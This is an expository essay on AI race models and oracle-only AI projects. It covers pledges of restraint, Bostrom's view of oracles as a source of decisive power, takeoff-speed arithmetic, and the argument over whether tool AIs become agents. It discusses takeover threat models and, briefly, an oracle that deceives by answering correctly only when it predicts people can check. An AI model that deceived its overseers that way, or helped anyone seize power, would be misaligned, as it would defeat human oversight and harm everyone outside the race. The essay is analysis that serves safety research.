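Most of the benefit of the visible pledge comes from the rival's reaction. The rival faces a slower competitor, so it can take precautions that would have slowed it down too much before. The oracle team gains as well, because its own chance of a safe victory rises from 25% to 33%. Visible, credible restraint is therefore much more beneficial than private restraint in this race.

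The difficulty is making the oracle team's promise credible. Once the rival has moved to 0.82, the oracle team could do better by secretly breaking its promise and choosing a safety level of about 0.70, its best option. This would increase its chance of a safe victory from 33% to 43%, but also the probability of disaster from 12% to 26%. A rival that foresees this has no reason to relax, especially if a good oracle is nearly an agent already, as Yudkowsky argued.

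An inspector could check that the oracle has no way to act, but would probably also learn how capable it is. In the 2013 model, knowledge about capabilities increases the danger. It would be better to confirm the restriction without revealing how capable the oracle is, if that is possible.

### When the lesson fails

The visible pledge works so well partly because it really slows the oracle team down. Suppose instead that building only an oracle slows the team by a quarter of a point and still provides full safety, which is closer to Karnofsky's view that tools are the natural way to build software. A rival that knows this faces a stronger competitor than before, so it cuts its own safety to about 0.42, and the probability of disaster is 20%. If the rival doesn't know and stays at 0.5, the probability is 14%. Both are much lower than the 44% when the pledge slows the team more and the rival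 doesn't know about it, although the rival's chance of a safe victory also falls, from 44% to about 14%. But announcing a restriction that slows the team so little alarms the rival instead of reassuring it. In the model, the two effects balance when the restriction slows the team by half a point, exactly as much as the team's safety work would have slowed it anyway.

A third team also makes a large difference. With m = 1 and e = 1, three teams would each choose a safety level of 1/3, and the probability of disaster would be 67%. If one team visibly pledges full safety, the other two still compete with each other. At their new equilibrium, each one's safety level equals its chance of winning. Since the restrained team wins only s³/3 of the time, s = (1 − s³/3)/2, which gives s ≈ 0.48. The restrained team then has less than a 4% chance of winning, so a pledge that would be worthwhile in a two-team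 race nearly concedes a three-team race. The probability of disaster falls only to 50%.

An oracle is not fully safe either, as Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had concluded in 2012, but a visible pledge still lowers the risk in the model. Suppose that the oracle team gives up the full point but its oracle causes a disaster in half of the races the team wins. In the two-team race, the total risk with a visible pledge then rises from 12% to 29%, which is still well below the 50% without any pledge, because the rival's extra care does not depend on how safe the oracle is. An unseen pledge would leave the risk at 50%.

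A more serious limitation for the question of power is that the model doesn't count a safe victory by a tyrant as a disaster. If the winner's AI works, the winner receives 1, whatever he does with it. People outside the race have no payoffs, and enmity measures only what the teams think of each other. In the table, the visible pledge more than doubles the chance that the rival wins safely, from 25% to 54%. If the rival is a government that would use its AI to rule everybody else, the pledge makes that outcome more likely than not.

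We can add the missing judgement ourselves. Suppose an outsider is content for the oracle team to win and considers rule by the rival some fraction w as bad as a disaster. The visible pledge leaves him better off even at w = 1. The unseen pledge does so only if w is below one-third, because it does little to prevent disaster and gives the rival most of the victories. An oracle project that fears a tyrant therefore has an extra reason to make sure its rivals can see the restriction, and to reconsider the restriction if they can't. An outsider who distrusts the oracle's operator as much as the rival gains less from either pledge, since both replace some of the disasters with dominance by one team or the other.

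### Luck, and rivals who come second

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, call this a strong assumption and replace it with a race in which a higher score only improves a state's odds. The race's "decisiveness" is how quickly those odds improve as the score rises. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state is strongly tempted to skimp on safety when a small lead almost guarantees victory. In a race that depends mostly on luck, skimping gains a state little, so it chooses to be safe.

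The finding that public information is dangerous also depends on how decisive a lead is. For one set of values with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues show that public knowledge of capabilities is worse than private knowledge only when a lead of half a point gives odds of winning of about 20 to 1 or more. In less decisive races, openness is safer, because states that discover a wide gap in their capabilities compete less. Inspecting an oracle project would then do less harm, or none.

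Emery-Xu and colleagues support their argument with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, and the American Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built quickly and by 1961 had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. South Africa, by contrast, kept its small nuclear arsenal secret and did not set off a race with its rivals. These cases illustrate the model but are a weak test of it, since the researchers chose them afterwards and each has other explanations.

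They also consider races in which the loser's carelessness adds to the danger, for example because every state runs risky tests along the way. In such races, states take fewer precautions, because each bears the whole burden of its own care while everybody shares the benefit. This makes winning less valuable to an oracle project. In the two-team example, if the rival kept its safety level of 0.82 but ran its agent whether it won or lost, a visible pledge would leave an 18% risk of disaster instead of 12%.

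*To regulate or not* (2019) makes the opposite assumption. Its developers race over many rounds, the unsafe ones move faster, and a disaster wipes out only the unsafe developer's own gains. A cautious developer in this model therefore has a selfish reason to choose the restricted machine.

### Seeing a rival stop

All the teams in the 2013 model choose once, at the same time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, object that such a model cannot address what rivals can observe or how they might coordinate over time. They study two firms that keep advancing a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at or before a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and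 disaster is certain.

When trust is so low that each firm thinks the other is probably reckless and will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may stop immediately or race to the end, depending on what each expects the other to do. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it reduces what a firm loses by waiting for the other to stop first. An oracle project that restricts itself at the start doesn't wait for its rival, but its rival may well wait.

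In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let two firms slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Only racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low, only restraint is when it is high, and both are possible in between. They find that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide new capabilities until it releases them, because it can build a lead before its rival responds. An oracle-only promise is quite exposed to this problem, since outsiders can see that a company's product only answers questions but may not know whether its engineers let the same model act inside the company.

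*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds a similar pattern in the mathematics of the game behind its experiment. When each player must be either always safe or always unsafe, both choose unsafe development if the maximum chance that it ends in ruin is below about 52%. Above about 92%, both choose safety, and between those figures either outcome is stable. In the experiment itself, falling behind drove human players towards unsafe development. This suggests that the oracle team may be more of a concern than its rival, because a visible restriction gives the rival room to be careful but makes the oracle team more likely to fall behind, and so more likely to abandon the restriction.

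### More than two laboratories

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also finds that a lone pledge has limited effect in a crowded race. It models three labs during a period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one lab slows almost to a halt, the others reduce their share only to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If a common rule holds all three to the same slow pace, the risk falls to 6%. One lab's restraint achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule does. In the three-team version of the 2013 race, the corresponding figure is 25%. The two figures are close by coincidence, since the models differ in many ways, but a lone pledge is weak in both for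 a similar reason, because the others are still racing each other.

Gan's figures are scenario values, not measurements. The 75%, for example, comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. His analysis of how rivals respond is more general. When one lab slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the commercial prize for leading is large enough relative to what each lab would be worth without it. Otherwise they speed up. With two labs, any prize is enough. With three, the prize must be more than three times that value, and with four, more than eight times. The two-team pledge is therefore close to the best case for how a rival responds.

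Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about the number of competitors through a different argument. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the industry spends more of it on speed and less on safety. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value. Commitment devices and mergers can help, but only in some environments. A merger would also help in the 2013 model by reducing the number of teams, but it would concentrate power in the merged team.

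Most of these models also treat the competitors as alike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of a race between two states, lists among its limitations that both players learn about safety at the same rate and that there are only two of them. In a race between an oracle project and an agent project, the competitors differ, and their machines would be dangerous in different ways.

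The effect of an oracle-only pledge also depends on whether the danger comes from building a powerful AI or from letting it act. In *Racing to Ruin* it comes entirely from development, so the pledge would remove none of it, and only stopping development would help. Gan assumes that at full speed half the danger comes from training stronger models and half from having them in use. If every lab kept a promise to build only oracles, and this removed all the danger from use without changing any lab's pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 50% on Gan's numbers.

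## Bostrom on oracles as a source of power, 2014 to 2015

The 2013 race model leaves out what a successful winner does with its AI. Nick Bostrom considered this in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He found oracles attractive for safety but also thought an oracle could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage. In his view, restricting a superintelligent AI to answering questions takes very little power away from its operator, so an obedient oracle is dangerous in the wrong hands.

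### Why an oracle could do what a genie does

Bostrom calls oracles, genies and sovereigns "castes" and argues that each can imitate or produce the others. A genie works as an oracle if its owner only commands it to answer questions. A sovereign works as a genie if its goal is to obey the spirit of the commands that people would have given a genie. An oracle's operator can ask for the easiest way to get a command carried out and receive step-by-step instructions, or even ask for the source code of a genie. Bostrom concludes that the castes differ in the safety precautions that each allows, and not really in "the ultimate capabilities that they would unlock".

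The word "ultimate" matters because the argument is about what an operator can eventually obtain. Instructions for building a factory are a poor substitute for the factory if he has no builders or needs the goods next week. Bostrom knew that human intermediaries cause delay but thought it would be small. He compares a genie that may build things only inside a sealed space with an oracle that produces a blueprint for people to inspect and follow. The genie's extra speed and convenience seem to him hardly worth the weaker containment.

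Bostrom gives no figure for the delay, and he weighs it against the safety gained rather than against a rival's progress. A three-month delay is trivial if it avoids a catastrophe, but it could let a rival who is only six weeks behind take the lead.

An operator who runs the genie's source code no longer has an oracle-only project. Even if nobody could convert the oracle into an agent, one of its answers could contain the code for one. A promise to build only an oracle therefore means little unless it also covers what people may build from its answers.

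The castes are also less interchangeable when the oracle answers questions in only one field. By "oracle" Bostrom usually means a system that is superintelligent in every field, but he also describes one that only accepts mathematical questions in a formal language. It might instantly solve almost any problem that the mathematical profession could solve by working together for a century. Its operator might learn to break codes but couldn't get advice on how to win over a general.

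Restricting the form of the answers is a weaker limit. An operator whose oracle answers only yes or no could still obtain a blueprint by asking about its text one bit at a time. A one-megabyte blueprint would take about eight million questions, or 93 days at one question per second.

### Bostrom's entries for oracles

Bostrom compares the castes in a table near the end of his tenth chapter. His entries for oracles are, in substance:

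- Methods of containing the AI apply fully.
- Methods of limiting the scope of its ambitions also apply fully.
- It has less need to understand human intentions and interests than a genie or a sovereign.
- If it answers only yes or no, its designers may not need a measure of how useful or informative an answer is.
- It is a source of great power and might give its operator a decisive strategic advantage.
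- It gives limited protection against foolish use by its operator.
- Even an untrustworthy oracle could supply answers that are hard to find but easy to verify.
- People may be able to check answers, weakly, by using several oracles.

Only the entries on power and foolish use count against the oracle, and Bostrom repeats both for the genie. A sovereign could also bring its sponsor great power, but once it is running, its operator cannot hijack it, and its designers might build in some protection against foolish use. An oracle's operator can change his mind with each question, whereas a sovereign's sponsor makes his main choice before he switches it on.

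A simple mechanical procedure can check a mathematical proof. Where checking takes a lot of work, Bostrom suggests in the entry on untrustworthy oracles that people verify a random sample of the answers. But he warns that a deceptive oracle might answer correctly only when it predicts that people can check. An operator who doesn't trust his oracle could therefore use its proofs, and any designs he can easily test, with some confidence, but he could not test a plan for seizing a government without starting to carry it out.

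### From answers to a decisive advantage

Bostrom doesn't set out how an operator would turn answers into dominance, but an earlier chapter of his book helps to reconstruct the steps. Katja Grace's summary of that chapter, *Superintelligence 8*, written for the same online reading group as her notes on oracles, lists six "superpowers" that could help an AI to take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. He was thinking of an AI that acts for itself, whereas with an oracle, a human operator would have to want the power and find people to carry out the work.

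The operator might start by making money, using the oracle to forecast which shares will rise or which product will sell and then placing the orders. In the discussion below Grace's notes, one reader worried that an AI trader might amass trillions of dollars, which its masters could spend on more powerful AI, among other things. Another replied that governments would sooner close the stock markets, or make buyers sign papers in person, than tolerate such dominance by one trader. Requiring signatures in person would hardly affect an oracle's operator, since people already place his orders, but closing the markets would stop his trading.

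A small project is unlikely to win by producing more than everybody else. Readers of *Superintelligence 7* discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano added that a thousandfold increase would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought that a firm that came to dominate the economy might well lose its assets to somebody with more force. The oracle project in the bottleneck example has a fivefold limit, so it could not come close to a thousandfold increase by doing ordinary work faster.

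A new invention could be worth far more than the time the oracle saved in designing it. An operator could ask for a weapon or a method of making chips that nobody else has, and people could build it from the oracle's blueprint. Christiano described a similar possibility in which AI research suddenly becomes much more valuable than other resources, and a company with 0.01% of the world's resources ends up with 90%. He considered this unlikely, partly because it would have to take everyone else by surprise, and thought that clearer communication could make it even less likely.

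The operator would also want plans and forecasts of their results. Bostrom describes an oracle that predicts what would happen if people launched a particular sovereign. It could show them pictures of that future, statistics on well-being and the life stories of a few typical people. If the future looked ruined, they could scrap the design and try another. An ambitious operator could test his own plans the same way. He could describe ten ways of gaining control of a government, ask what each would lead to and discard the failures. The oracle could also draft what he should say to each minister or general, but he would have to say it himself, and they could refuse.

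Finally, the operator could ask the oracle to design its own successor. Once engineers had built it, he could repeat all his earlier questions and get better answers. He could also ask for the source code of a genie, and then leave the hacking, the persuasion and much of the organising to it. This would remove most of the limits of relying on people, but also the safety that made him choose an oracle. He might be tempted to do it if his own people became reluctant to help him.

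How far all this would take him depends on how much power intelligence brings. The Oxford Martin School's page for *Superintelligence* compares the position we may be in with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on us than on them. Grace quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis's objection that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had produced no comparable gain in power. Bostrom had said that a supercomputer would be to us as we are to a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant to a mouse.

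Davis's objection is serious for an AI that starts with only its intelligence. It is weaker if the operator is a government, which already has an army, tax revenue and factories and may need only a few good designs to pull ahead of its rivals. A private group would need far more from its oracle. Grace similarly argued that the United States might have used the atomic bomb to dominate the world, but that any small group involved would have found this hard.

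### An oracle that works as intended

Bostrom warns that somebody could misuse an oracle even if it works exactly as intended and deceives no one. The power it gives its operator might be illegitimate, and he might not use it for the common good. The oracle could also be extremely dangerous for the operator. For example, he might ask for a plan to achieve some outcome, follow it, and get a result that meets his literal request but that nobody wanted.

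Clay Farris Naff, a science and religion writer, illustrated the warning in the discussion of *Superintelligence 15*. He imagined a narcissistic, aggressive man in charge of a superintelligent oracle or genie, and offered Henry VIII, Stalin and Kim Jong-un as examples of what to expect. He thought such men are far from rare but that institutions usually constrain them. Naff concluded that this risk counts against the oracle, even though it seems safe, and is a reason to give an AI some autonomy, such as the ability to refuse a genocidal command.

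Naff is probably right that the choice of operator would matter enormously, since people who badly want power are the most likely to compete for the job. But a ruler with an oracle still needs officials and soldiers, so the oracle does not remove institutions by itself. It gives him much better advice on how to divide, bribe or frighten them.

### Bostrom's remedies

An oracle could have Naff's ability to refuse without acting in the world. Bostrom suggests building one that declines to answer whenever it predicts that answering would have catastrophic consequences, according to some rough criteria. This is more robust than a list of forbidden questions. An operator could get past the list by splitting a weapon design into a hundred innocent-looking questions, but he might not get past an oracle that predicts what he will do with the answers.

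The criteria are hard to write. A designer can describe the deaths of a million people fairly clearly, but not the point at which a popular president becomes a dictator. Strict criteria would make the oracle refuse to give a lot of legitimate advice about elections, policing and defence, while loose ones would let a patient operator take power gradually. Somebody also has to write the criteria and keep the operator from changing them. If the operator controls the code, the refusal protects the public from his accidents and from outsiders who steal access, but offers little protection against his deliberate misuse.

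Bostrom also says that the rules on which questions people ask, in what order, and how they report and share the answers could matter greatly. Such rules could require several people to approve each question. One of Naff's readers compared this to a nuclear launch, which takes more than one key, and then asked how anybody could know that all the key-holders were honest. Requiring five officials to agree is better than letting one decide alone, but the five can still conspire against everyone else.

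Publishing every answer would be a stronger check, because the operator could not build a secret lead. It would also give everyone any weapon design the operator asked for. A project could publish only the harmless answers, but whoever decided which ones were harmless would know things the public didn't. A sharing rule spreads power most safely when the answers concern medicine or mathematics, but a would-be dictator would most want other kinds of answers.

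A more radical remedy is to build a sovereign instead. Bostrom suggests people could design one to give nobody special influence over the outcome and to resist later attempts to change its goals. Its makers could specify its goal indirectly, for instance as whatever is "maximally fair and morally right", without knowing what this would mean in practice. Factions might find it easier to agree because none could tell whether it would gain. He compares the arrangement to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it.

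Building a sovereign to serve everybody deals with the operator's power after the launch but not before it. A project that can build such a sovereign can probably build one that serves only itself, so its leaders must decline power they could take. They must also get the design right the first time, as Bostrom acknowledges, because nobody may be able to correct a sovereign afterwards. With an oracle, people can stop following the advice if they notice something wrong. That is a strong argument for the oracle for someone who trusts the operator more than the designers' skill.

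Bostrom combines the two approaches in what he calls ratification. People first build an oracle solely to predict what a proposed sovereign would do, and a reviewer then decides whether to launch the sovereign. He would give the reviewer only a simple veto, which she could use a few times before the whole project ended. Otherwise, she could shape the future to her own taste by rejecting every draft she disliked.

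To see why the limit on vetoes matters, suppose that one draft in a thousand happens to favour the reviewer, and that each draft is independent of the others. With three vetoes she sees at most four drafts, and the chance that at least one favours her is 0.4%. With a thousand vetoes it is 63%. But the limit works only if nobody can secretly use the oracle for more previews. Bostrom points out that the preview might also destroy the agreement the sovereign was meant to produce, because opposing factions would see who was going to lose.

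Bostrom's remedies shift trust from the operator to whoever writes the criteria, holds the keys or designs the sovereign. That can still be an improvement if those people are more numerous or easier to hold to account. Bostrom thought that an oracle would seem simply better than a sovereign if safety methods were all that mattered, but that the risk of a corrupt or unwise operator made the ranking uncertain.

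### How much delay a leader can afford

A project with a long lead could be more relaxed about restricting its AI. Bostrom argues that how much a lead matters depends on the speed of the "takeoff", the passage from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, and a slow one lasts years or decades. He considers it highly unlikely that two projects would go through a fast takeoff at the same time, because the first would almost certainly finish before the second began. In a slow takeoff, several projects would probably advance together, and perhaps none would ever gain an overwhelming lead.

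To gauge typical leads, Bostrom looks at six technologies over which the superpowers competed in the twentieth century. The runner-up was about 49 months behind with the fission bomb, 36 with the fusion bomb, 4 with satellites, 1 with human spaceflight, 4 with intercontinental missiles and 60 with missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. He concludes that a lead typically lasts from a few months to a few years.

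Bostrom doesn't calculate how much a leader could slow down and still finish first, so the arithmetic here is an addition to his argument. Suppose that the takeoff takes an unrestricted project a time T, and that the leader begins it a time L before an unrestricted rival. The rival finishes L + T after the leader's start. A leader that works k times more slowly because of its restriction finishes after kT, so it still comes first if

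k < 1 + L/T.

The table gives this limit for three leads, the longest being the one that the United States had with the fission bomb.

| Length of the takeoff (T) | Lead of 1 month | Lead of 6 months | Lead of 49 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 5.3 times slower | 27 times | 214 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 7 times | 50 times |
| 1 year | 1.08 times | 1.5 times | 5.1 times |
| 10 years | 1.01 times | 1.05 times | 1.4 times |

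A project with a six-month lead that works seven times slower than its rival, as in the bottleneck example, would just finish first if the takeoff lasted a month but would lose badly if it lasted a year. A fast takeoff therefore seems to favour the restrained leader.

However, the restriction probably wouldn't slow the project by the same factor in both cases. A takeoff can last a week only if machines do nearly everything at their own speed, so waiting for human decisions would slow it by a large factor. Suppose instead that the restriction adds a fixed amount of human time H, during which people read the oracle's designs, approve them and install them. The leader then finishes after T + H and the rival after T + L, so the leader comes first if H is less than L, however long the takeoff is. A thousand one-hour decisions, taken one after another, fill 25 working weeks, so a six-month lead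 leaves just enough time for them but not for two thousand.

The delay then depends on how many times the work has to pause for a person. A thousandfold increase in an AI's capability is about ten doublings. If the oracle delivered each doubling as a finished design, and people took a week to review and install it, their work would add only ten weeks. But if each doubling depended on several hundred experiments that people had to start and interpret, six months might be far too short.

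An equation in Bostrom's book gives another way to estimate the delay. He treats an AI's rate of improvement as the effort applied to improving it divided by the difficulty of doing so. In his example, people alone double the AI's capability every 18 months until it reaches a "crossover", where the AI contributes as much to its own improvement as everyone else combined. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 18 months of the crossover the AI is about a thousand times more capable.

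We can add the oracle restriction by supposing that people manage to use only a fraction f of what the AI could contribute. If I is its capability and c is the constant effort from outside, the growth equation becomes

dI/dt = I(c + fI),

and starting from I = c, the explosive growth arrives after 18 × log₂(1 + 1/f) months. With f = 1 this is Bostrom's 18 months. With f = 0.5 it is 28.5 months, and with f = 0.1 it is 62. An unrestricted rival that reached the crossover six months later would finish at 24 months. The oracle project would therefore need to use about two-thirds of what its AI could contribute in order to stay ahead, which is harder the more its improvements depend on experiments.

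A leader who finishes first still has to stop its rivals. Bostrom gives the example of a takeoff that takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A leader with a six-month head start reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover, and Bostrom thinks it could use that time to disable the competing project. An oracle's operator has to do this through people, by sending inspectors, passing a law, or organising a cyberattack or an air raid. If that takes three months, only three months of the lead are left to cover the delay caused by the restriction. The limit on the slowdown then falls from a factor of 1.5 to 1.25 for a one-year takeoff, and from 27 to 14 for a one-week takeoff.

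The restriction might also shorten the leading project's lead. Bostrom observes that organisations run by people find it hard to keep secrets, while an AI would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach or bribe. An oracle project still has human employees, and they can copy the oracle's written answers. Spies and public information helped the followers in many of the historical races Bostrom discusses. But a small, disciplined group can keep a valuable answer to itself for a while. British government cryptographers knew two central ideas of modern cryptography from the early 1970s, years before academics discovered them independently.

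All of this assumes that rivals don't react before the takeoff. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 7*, Christiano agreed that a very fast change could bring a decisive advantage, especially if most of the world did not expect it. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He also expected the world to be much better prepared for conflict by the time human-level AI looked plausible. If he is right, an oracle project in a gradual takeoff is less likely to be suddenly defeated, but its operator is also less likely to dominate everyone else.

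### The costs of oversight in a world with many AIs

The head-start calculation has one leader and one rival, whereas Grace considered a world in which many AIs work side by side, some under close human direction and some not. In her notes on chapter 10, she calls human direction and direction by the machine's own goals rough substitutes. Somebody has to care about the result, so a person must do more of the directing when the machine does less.

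At first this might be only a small disadvantage, because powerful AIs could leave plenty of people free to supervise. But Grace thought the need for supervisors might eventually limit how many such AIs could operate. If each AI needs an hour of supervision a day, a person working eight hours can supervise eight, and a company that wants to run a million needs 125,000 supervisors. A competitor whose AIs need no supervision can run as many as its computers allow.

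An oracle may answer instantly and still be hard to use on a large scale, because each additional line of questions needs another person to act on the answers. The restriction would therefore be a small burden for an operator who wants one excellent war plan, but a heavy one for an operator who wants to run ten thousand businesses. Bostrom's worry about a decisive advantage fits the operator who wants the war plan better.

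Grace left open which caste would win out if people developed them in parallel for similar uses, and asked how well genies would do in a world with many sovereigns. She also doubted that oversight would always be worth the slowdown. An AI has to choose which features of a complicated plan to mention, and if it misunderstands what its user values, it may leave out the one the user would have objected to. The user could then accept the full slowdown and still approve a disaster, which for a restrained project is worse than losing the race.

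### Whether restraint only hands the prize to somebody else

A leader who agrees with Vinge that somebody else will build whatever he forgoes may see no point in holding back. Bostrom discusses this reasoning in his fourteenth chapter, using the example of a technology that gives a small benefit to the country that develops it and a larger harm to everybody. If others would develop it anyway, even a largely altruistic developer might go ahead so that his own country at least gets the benefit.

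Bostrom replies that even if people will eventually develop every important capability that is possible, it doesn't follow that steering technology is futile. It still matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. His principle of differential technological development recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that reduce the danger, instead of trying to stop research altogether.

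This gives an oracle project a more modest purpose than permanent abstention. The project could build the oracle first and use it to study the safety of later agents, for instance by asking it to find a flaw in a proposed design. Bostrom counts an oracle's relative safety as a reason to prefer an oracle as the first superintelligence. Some delay may be useful, since he expects the risk of an intelligence explosion to fall considerably over several decades as people learn more about controlling AI. But a delay of a few months at the end of a race would bring only a little of that benefit, and only if the project in second place was also restrained.

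### Dewey's four strategies

Daniel Dewey, then a researcher at Oxford, asked how the world could permanently end this danger in *Long-Term Strategies for Ending Existential Risk from Fast Takeoff* (2015). If every AI project carries some risk of a disastrous fast takeoff, he reasoned, humanity's chance of survival shrinks with each new project until something ends the period of risk. For example, if each project has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of surviving twenty independent projects is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If one of the twenty builds a perfectly safe oracle and does nothing more, the chance rises only to 38%.

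Dewey found four kinds of strategy that could plausibly end the risk. Governments could coordinate internationally to control dangerous projects. Somebody could build a sovereign AI that prevents such projects. What Dewey called an AI-empowered project could use AI that it directs to gain a decisive advantage and then stop the others. Or somebody could gain a decisive advantage through another technology. He thought a good strategy must also cope with governments that take over or restrict AI projects, and with developers who are unable or unwilling to invest enough in safety.

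An oracle fits most naturally into the AI-empowered project, because its operator could ask it how to find and stop other projects. But stopping every dangerous project would take continuing work by inspectors, police and perhaps soldiers. Restricting the AI to answering questions would therefore make this strategy slower than enforcement by a sovereign, and would leave more people able to object to how the operator used his advantage. An oracle could also help with international coordination, for instance by proposing inspection methods that every side could trust, so that no single project would need to dominate the rest.

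*Narrow AI Nanny*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a version of the AI-empowered project that doesn't require superintelligence. The intelligence service of a nuclear superpower gains a decisive advantage through narrow AI, which is good only at particular tasks. It then sets up a global surveillance state to find and stop anybody who might build an unauthorised general AI. Much of the AI's work in this plan is prediction, which an oracle could do, and human police could make the arrests. The scheme might well prevent a reckless project from destroying the world, but it would also put everyone else under permanent surveillance by one intelligence service.

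## Whether agents outcompete tools: the dispute from 2014 to 2023

Bostrom had pointed out that an oracle's operator could ask it for the source code of an agent. Between 2014 and 2023, several writers argued about how strongly competition would push operators to do so. They mostly discussed tools in Karnofsky's sense, which have the same human bottleneck as oracles, so their arguments about competition largely apply to oracle projects too. Machine learning was changing every year, and some of their claims about it were guesses.

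### The best plan may be to build an agent

Stuart Armstrong gave the shortest argument in a 2014 forum post, *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal using only the resources he controls, such as energy, money and influence. The best plan uses those resources most effectively, and they include the tool itself, which may be cleverer than anyone on his staff. Armstrong argued that for almost any goal, the best plan is therefore to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and that this plan gets better as the tool gets cleverer.

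Armstrong thought the operator might turn the tool into an agent without noticing. The operator might follow a complicated plan that did this as a side effect, or that copied the tool's software into another design. Or he might consult the tool so often, and follow its advice so reliably, that it effectively became an agent.

In the earlier bottleneck example, a ten-year programme took the oracle project 25 months and the unrestricted project under four. If an operator asked his oracle for the fastest way to finish, it would rank the unrestricted plan first. He could tell it to consider only plans in which it remains an oracle, and it would give him the 25-month plan. But he, or anyone with the authority to overrule him, could still find out at any time how much longer that plan would take.

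One reader objected that an AI able to plan its own conversion into an agent must already be an agent. That depends on the definition. If an agent is something that carries out actions, a system can describe an agent without being one. If planning is enough, the system was already an agent, and the project was wrong to think it had a harmless tool. Under either definition, someone still has to connect the software to bank accounts and machines, and by Armstrong's argument, the operator has a reason to do so.

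Another reader thought that a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would not turn itself into an agent that wanted paperclips forever, because such an agent would never stop. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" doesn't limit what the plan contains. A third reader asked how to keep people from gradually making a tool more of an agent when each step seems like a good idea. This last worry is the most realistic, since it doesn't depend on the machine's plans. For example, an operator might let an oracle send routine emails, then place small orders, then larger ones.

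Armstrong was confident of his argument only in a toy example, and said the real question was how far it generalised. The argument would look weaker if capable oracles, asked for plans that could include agents, usually recommended plans without them because the goal depended mainly on land, money or political consent.

### Acting faster than people can approve

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern made a much longer case. Most of his examples come from research published between 2016 and 2018, though he kept adding to the essay later. He claimed that agents act better and faster than people who follow advice, and that agents become more intelligent than tools because they can choose what to learn from. If both claims are true, users of agents have two advantages over users of tools, and any agreement to use only tools is very unstable.

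Gwern illustrated the speed claim with high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each decision (h = 0.5 in the bottleneck formula), the firm can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, however fast its program becomes.

Removing the supervisor also speeds up the firm more as the AI gets faster. If the program and the supervisor each take half a second, removing the supervisor makes the firm twice as fast. If engineers then make the program a hundred times faster, the firm is 101 times as fast without the supervisor as with one. Gwern concluded that a firm might accept an AI that was worse in many other respects if it could work well enough without a person.

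A human supervisor can make decisions worse as well as slower. In "advanced chess", each side is a human working with a chess program. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the work to the programs but still helped by choosing among the suggested moves. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, because the opposing program could exploit even a slip of the mouse.

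Chess suits machines unusually well, because everybody agrees what winning means and the result is known within hours. A minister who asks an oracle how to reform a tax system may not know exactly what he wants until he sees the options, and may wait years for the result. People will probably remain useful for longer in this kind of work, but the unclear goals and slow results also make it hard for them to notice when they have stopped being useful.

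Gwern thought that users really want results. A traveller wants to be at his destination, and good directions are only a substitute for that. He allowed that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about failures that strike a whole fleet at once might slow the move from tools to agents, but he expected the pressure for it to remain. One of his examples was the American drone programme, in which the Air Force had great difficulty finding enough pilots to oversee its drones. By 2019, he wrote, the Pentagon had begun in its papers to retreat from promises never to use fully autonomous drones, and to discuss weapons whose actions people could only audit afterwards.

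On this view, a project whose AI only answers questions loses wherever seconds matter or supervisors are scarce, but loses little where the work takes months for other reasons. Gwern's claim would look doubtful if firms or armies that kept people in charge of fast decisions stayed competitive for years with rivals that didn't.

### Learning by acting

Gwern considered his second claim more important. His clearest example was AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo first learned to predict the next move in records of human games, which brought it to professional level. It then played against itself, trying tactics that never appeared in those records, and became better than any human player.

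A simpler case shows why it helps to choose what to learn from. Suppose a laboratory wants to know, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 at which a material fails. It needs roughly a thousand tests if it picks temperatures at random, but only ten if it always tests the middle of the remaining range, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. In general, the number of tests needed to reach an error rate ε grows like 1/ε with random testing and like log(1/ε) with well-chosen tests. Gwern cited this result for a toy problem and did not promise such large gains everywhere.

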